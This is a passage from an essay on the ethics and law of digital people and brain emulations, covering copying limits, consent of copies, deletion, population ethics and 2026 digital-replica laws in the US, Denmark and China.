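Digital people could also live anywhere that computers can run, so they could settle space much more easily than biological humans. Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that about 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century we delay settling our local supercluster of galaxies, if those lives would run on computers. Even a trillionth of that would be far more than the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far.

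But hardly any of this requires copies of the dead. New people could fill the galaxy just as well as the schoolteacher could. The best reason to keep her in particular is that she might want to go on living, as most people do when they are well. It might also be good for some minds from 2030 to help decide what to do with the far future, since AI systems and heavily edited copies might otherwise decide it alone.

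### Making room for newcomers

A copy that never leaves takes up hardware that a new person could have used. Suppose that there is room for K people at a time and that each stays for L years on average. If the total is steady, the number of newcomers each year is

K ÷ L

A world with room for 10 billion people can have 125 million births a year if each person lives 80 years, but only 1.25 million if each lives 8,000 years.

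Settling space would help less and less. Settlers who spread in every direction at a fixed speed reach a volume proportional to t³ after t years, so their room grows at a yearly rate of about 3/t. That rate is about 3 percent in year 100 but only 0.03 percent in year 10,000.

One very long life may be as good a use of hardware as a hundred ordinary ones, so old copies shouldn't necessarily have to make way for new ones. But the people who arrived first would be deciding this, and they would have an interest in staying. Some of them might be rulers, who could use copies of themselves to stay in power indefinitely.

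If nobody limits copying, the new copies may be poor. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes workers who earn no more than they cost to run, and whose owners switch them off whenever convenient. In the discussion at *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson replied that earning a low wage is not like being a slave. He said that most people in history were poor, and that poor copies could be free of pain, hunger and illness, in surroundings we would call luxurious. Another reader answered that in a competitive enough economy, the copies would keep the luxury only as long as it didn't distract them from work.

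Hanson's reply is reasonable for copies that control their own surroundings. But if someone else controls a copy's surroundings, the copy is comfortable only as long as that person wants it to be.

### A brain image that outlives its owner

Karnofsky warns that a world of digital people could quickly become dystopian if anyone who owned a server could run whatever they liked on it, including copies of other people. "Lena", a 2021 short story by the British writer qntm, describes such a world in the form of an encyclopedia article.

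In 2031, a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo lets a laboratory scan his brain, and the result is the first human brain image that runs without crashing. At first, researchers ask his permission before duplicating it, but later unauthorised copies spread. He tries to stop them, but American courts rule that he has no right to control how people use the image. He dies in 2073, and the copying continues. Altogether, his copies live through more than 150 billion years of experience.

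The image is popular partly because it is so old. Acevedo entered the scanner before anyone knew what people would do with such files, so each new copy wakes cheerful and curious about the experiment it is going to help with. Copies of people scanned later tend to wake in terror, because they know what has happened to them. But Acevedo's copies know nothing about the world after 2031, so as language and technology change, operators find it harder to explain tasks to them and the image becomes less useful.

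The title refers to Lena Forsén. For decades, engineers tested image software with a photograph of her from a 1972 issue of *Playboy*, and she eventually asked them to stop.

The story's economics look doubtful in 2026. A firm that wanted a vehicle driven or a picture analysed would use AI, which is far cheaper and doesn't have to be briefed on the last fifty years. But cheap AI would not protect Acevedo from somebody who wanted a human victim, or a human subject for an experiment that no ethics board would approve. That person might not care how productive he was, and would eventually be able to afford him as prices fell.

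Keeping a file in several archives makes it less likely to be lost but easier to steal. Suppose that each archive holding the teacher's scan has a 1 percent chance a year of letting a copy escape. The chance of a leak within a century is 63 percent with one archive and 95 percent with three. Encrypting the file and splitting the key would help while it was in storage, but anyone who runs the copy has to decrypt it first. After a leak, no one could be sure of getting every copy back.

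### Agreeing on a copy's behalf

Acevedo agreed to a scan without knowing what he was agreeing to. A better-informed person might still be unable to agree on behalf of a copy, even one that wakes up the next morning. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a digital person who orders a temporary copy to help finish a report. The customer only half listens to the company's explanation, goes to sleep, and wakes up as the copy, protesting, "I didn't want to BE the copy!"

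The other version reminds the copy that they both signed up for this. If the copy refuses to work, it will still stop existing that night, and they will miss the deadline. When the copy still refuses, the other version offers it retirement among other slow-running copies. It could also stay at normal speed, but then neither of them could ever make a temporary copy again.

Karnofsky expects that most people would think through this conversation before ordering a copy, which would prevent some of these disputes. But the copy in his sketch objects even though it has the same memories and values as the person who placed the order the day before, because it is now the one who has to bear the consequences. A copy of the teacher in 2230 would have the same reason to object, along with others that had built up over two centuries.

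Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He is afraid that he will lose his ideals, so he binds his later self by signing a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it.

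The Russian loses only some land, but a copy would lose much more under an agreement that let an employer hurt or delete it. And if the copy has changed so much that it is better described as the teacher's descendant, she had no right to make that agreement, just as she would have no right to sell her great-grandchildren's labour.

The teacher could still decide a good deal in advance. Parents create people without their consent, and we mostly judge that decision by whether the child can expect a decent life. She could reasonably authorise a copy on the same basis, name the people who may run it and leave it some money, but she could not give up the copy's right to object later. A refusal to be copied at all would be easier to respect, because there would be no copy whose wishes it overrode.

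Consent is also weak protection when one person's agreement can produce a million workers. Commenters on *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that some people don't identify with their copies and would agree to be copied with almost no guarantees about what happened to the copies. Some facing starvation would even let an employer experiment on their minds if it promised little more than not to leave them in severe pain. An employer who needs only one willing person out of eight billion will probably find one, and if it can edit minds, it could simply make a copy that agrees to anything.

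### What a conscious copy would be owed

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman argue that two minds with the same abilities and experiences matter equally, even if one runs on a computer or came into existence in a different way. They also suggest saving the states of AI systems that people may have mistreated, so that a wiser society could restart them and make amends.

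The same policy would suit emulations, at least early ones. Storing 4 petabytes in the cheapest cloud storage costs $48,000 a year, as much as running an early emulation for 72 minutes, so an owner who could afford to run one could hardly claim that it was too expensive to store. Hanson's plumber, who splits into a thousand copies every morning, would be a harder case. After a year there would be 365,000 files, and keeping them would cost $17.5 billion a year unless the software stored only their differences from the original snapshot.

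A copy might also want to stop. Pausing it is a sensible first step, because it can change its mind when it wakes, though it could lose everyone it knows during a long pause. Deletion is more complicated than a biological person's death, because someone could start the copy again from an older snapshot. If the copy hated its life, it might want its owner to delete the older snapshots too, but another copy made from the same snapshot might be enjoying life and want to keep them.

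One fair rule would let each copy decide about itself and about the snapshots taken since it began its separate life. Earlier snapshots would belong equally to every copy that came from them. One copy's request would still be evidence of what another might want. If three copies of the teacher had been treated well and each had asked to stop, it would be wrong to start a fourth just to see whether it felt differently.

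Limits on copying could prevent much of the poverty that Bostrom describes. In the scheme from *Superintelligence 18*, each lineage supports its own members. A yearly quota, tied to economic growth, was later added for copies that wanted to leave and become independent. Those over the quota could wait in storage. Under the original proposal, a lineage that ran short of money could delete members that were exact copies, but not those that were more like children. A critic asked how the law would tell the two apart, since one gradually turns into the other. He added that if a lineage could kill its members, it could also threaten to, so a ban on abusing them would be hard to enforce.

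A simpler limit would require whoever creates a copy to pay in advance to run it for a century, much like the prepaid contracts in *Digital People FAQ*. At $10 an hour and 3 percent interest, that would cost about $2.8 million, enough to stop people from making copies casually. Hanson objected in the same discussion to limiting population in order to guarantee abundance for those who already exist, because he considers never coming to exist the worst poverty of all.

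### Replacing a copy with a happier one

Whether Hanson's objection works depends on whether it is bad for people never to exist. The same question affects whether an owner may delete one copy to make room for a happier one.

Suppose that the teacher's copy has fifty years ahead of it, each worth 6 units of wellbeing, and that the same chips could run a new and happier mind whose years are worth 8. On the total view, the best outcome is the one that contains the most wellbeing:

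50 × 8 = 400 for the new mind and 50 × 6 = 300 for the teacher

The total view therefore favours deleting her. Somebody who thinks ending a life is bad in itself could subtract a penalty from the first figure, and any penalty above 100 would save her. But a fixed penalty would save her only until somebody designed an even happier mind.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Deleting the teacher is worse for her, but declining to create the new mind is worse for nobody because no one exists to miss out. This view protects existing copies more than future ones. If an owner creates a mind whose life is barely worth living when they could have created a different, happier one, neither mind has a complaint. The owner has less of an excuse for starting the teacher's snapshot in a bad environment instead of a good one, because the teacher would remember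 the same life either way and could reasonably say that things could have gone better for her.

An owner might instead edit the teacher, step by step, until she had the same mind as the happier replacement. Both methods end with the same software on the same chips. But if she understood and welcomed each step, her plans could change along with her, and nobody would lose a future they still wanted. That seems to be a real moral difference, even if a philosopher would say that the original teacher was gone in both cases.

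The total view also gives little support to human copies in particular. The 20,000 chips that run one early emulation could run at least 1,250 copies of a leading AI model. If those copies were conscious and each had even a hundredth of the teacher's wellbeing, their total would be more than twelve times hers. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom call minds that can get far more wellbeing from the same resources "super-beneficiaries".

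They also describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. On the total view, this is nearly as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could still do very well if the economy grew enough. Running ten billion human copies at $10 an hour each would cost about $880 trillion a year, which is 0.01 percent of an economy some 70,000 times as large as today's. At 3 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that size in a little under four centuries. The compromise depends on the super-beneficiaries, or whoever controls them, continuing to honour it.

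### The law at the end of 2026

No government has decided what a conscious copy would be owed. Current laws and bills deal with replicas, and their sponsors mostly want to stop scams, fake endorsements and unauthorised performances.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. In California, heirs control digital replicas of a dead person's voice or likeness in films and recordings for seventy years, but only if the person's identity had commercial value when they died. New York has a similar condition and a forty-year limit. Tennessee's law protects everybody for ten years after death, and for longer if the heirs keep using the likeness commercially. The schoolteacher's family would have some rights in Tennessee but probably none in California.

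The proposed NO FAKES Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2026, would create a national right over digital replicas of people. According to Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert* (2026), it would cover the living and the dead, famous or not. People could license their replicas while alive, but nobody could transfer the right itself until after the person's death. Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) reports that the right would last for up to seventy years after death, and that platforms hosting unauthorised replicas could owe up to $750,000 per work. Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* (2026) notes exemptions for news, parody, and non-commercial research by nonprofit archives and universities.

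The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, although three Republican senators raised concerns about free speech. The full Senate had not voted on it by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Denmark is also close to a decision. Its government first hoped to have a law in force by 31 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Sense Of Self*, but an election delayed it. The culture minister introduced a new bill, L 49, on 8 October. The bill went to a committee after its first reading on 22 October, according to RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana*. The government wants it to take effect on 1 January 2027.

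The Danish bill would forbid publishing realistic imitations of someone's appearance, voice or movements without consent, until fifty years after that person's death. IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* (2026) explains that the publisher would have to prove consent, that people could withdraw consent for future publication, and that courts could order removal. But the bill would not stop anyone from making or keeping a replica in private.

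In China, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* reports that surviving relatives can claim damages if an unauthorised replica of a dead person harms that person's name, image or reputation. The guidelines create no new law but set out how judges should apply existing laws, including the Civil Code, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Under the Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue, followed by siblings, grandparents and grandchildren, but great-grandchildren cannot.

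In April, China's internet regulator published draft rules on digital humans that went further. Companies would need separate consent to build a digital human from someone's sensitive personal data, and would have to deregister it if the person withdrew consent, according to the law firm Han Kun. Other rules, in force since 15 July, ban companies from offering virtual relatives to minors. Under those rules, a Chinese company could not sell a replica like Ahmad's, which was meant for children who never knew their grandfather.

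| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Protection after death | If the teacher dies in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | 70 years | Until 2100, if her identity had commercial value |
| New York | In force | 40 years | Until 2070, on a similar condition |
| Tennessee | In force | 10 years, or longer with commercial use | Until 2040 or later |
| NO FAKES Act | Awaiting a Senate vote | Up to 70 years | Until 2100 at the latest |
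| Denmark, L 49 | In committee | 50 years | Until the end of 2080 |
| China, Civil Code | In force, with new court guidelines | While close relatives are alive | Until her last grandchild dies |

By 2230, none of these except perhaps Tennessee's would still protect her. Even in 2031, the American and Danish bills would not cover a replica that only wrote text, because they protect a person's voice and visible features, not how the person writes or thinks.

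### When relatives disagree

These laws barely cover disagreements within families. Muldoon asks whether one relative's wish for a companion gives them the right to display a replica where other mourners will see it. If the teacher's son kept a text replica on his own computer and her daughter wanted it deleted, neither bill would help the daughter. A company's terms of service might matter more than the law. In *Who Owns the Dead?*, Pacheco da Silva argues that the market for replicas exploits a gap in personality rights, which lawmakers designed for living people, and that platforms use contracts to claim rights over the identities they reconstruct.

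A family can also consent to a replica without asking the person who will talk to it. The Straits Times' *China seeks to rein in risks from AI ‘digital humans’* describes a video of an elderly Chinese woman on a call with an avatar of her dead son, believing it was him. Her family had ordered the avatar from a company called Super Brain after he died in a car accident. The company's founder called this a "well-intentioned lie" and said the company always gets the family's consent.

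For replicas that feel nothing, a reasonable rule would be to follow the dead person's instructions, especially a refusal. If the person left none, any close relative could keep a private replica but would need the others' agreement to publish it. Anyone who talked to the replica would have to know it was a replica. After everyone who knew the person had died, an archive could treat the replica much as it treats old letters.

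### Who could speak for the copy

These laws protect a dead person's likeness and relatives, not the copy. 何, 宋 and colleagues explain in *虚拟数字人系列之二* that a virtual human is not a person under China's Civil Code and has no personality rights of its own. The American states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

The replica laws could do real harm if applied to an emulation. Suppose the teacher's heirs sold the rights to her voice in 2090 and somebody started a conscious emulation of her in 2095. Under a law like the NO FAKES Act, the buyer might be able to have the emulation's recordings taken down because she was using her own voice without a licence. If a court ordered an unauthorised emulation destroyed, as it might with counterfeit goods, the order could kill a conscious being.

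Emulations would therefore need different rules, set before anyone ran the first one. The copy should be able to stop itself, after a waiting period in which it can reconsider. The owner of the hardware should be able to stop paying to run the copy, but should have to hand over the file in usable form rather than delete it. Heirs could keep their say over the teacher's letters and photographs, but should have no say over whether her copy lives.

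A copy whose owner controls everything it sees and hears may have no way to ask for help, so somebody else would have to be able to intervene if the owner mistreated it. An independent guardian could be allowed to inspect the copy, pause it and move it to another host, but not to delete it. The guardian would need authority in whichever country the server was in, and would have to be replaced many times over two centuries. A guardian might also find a mistreated copy of the teacher in 2230, pause her, and then find nobody willing to run her.
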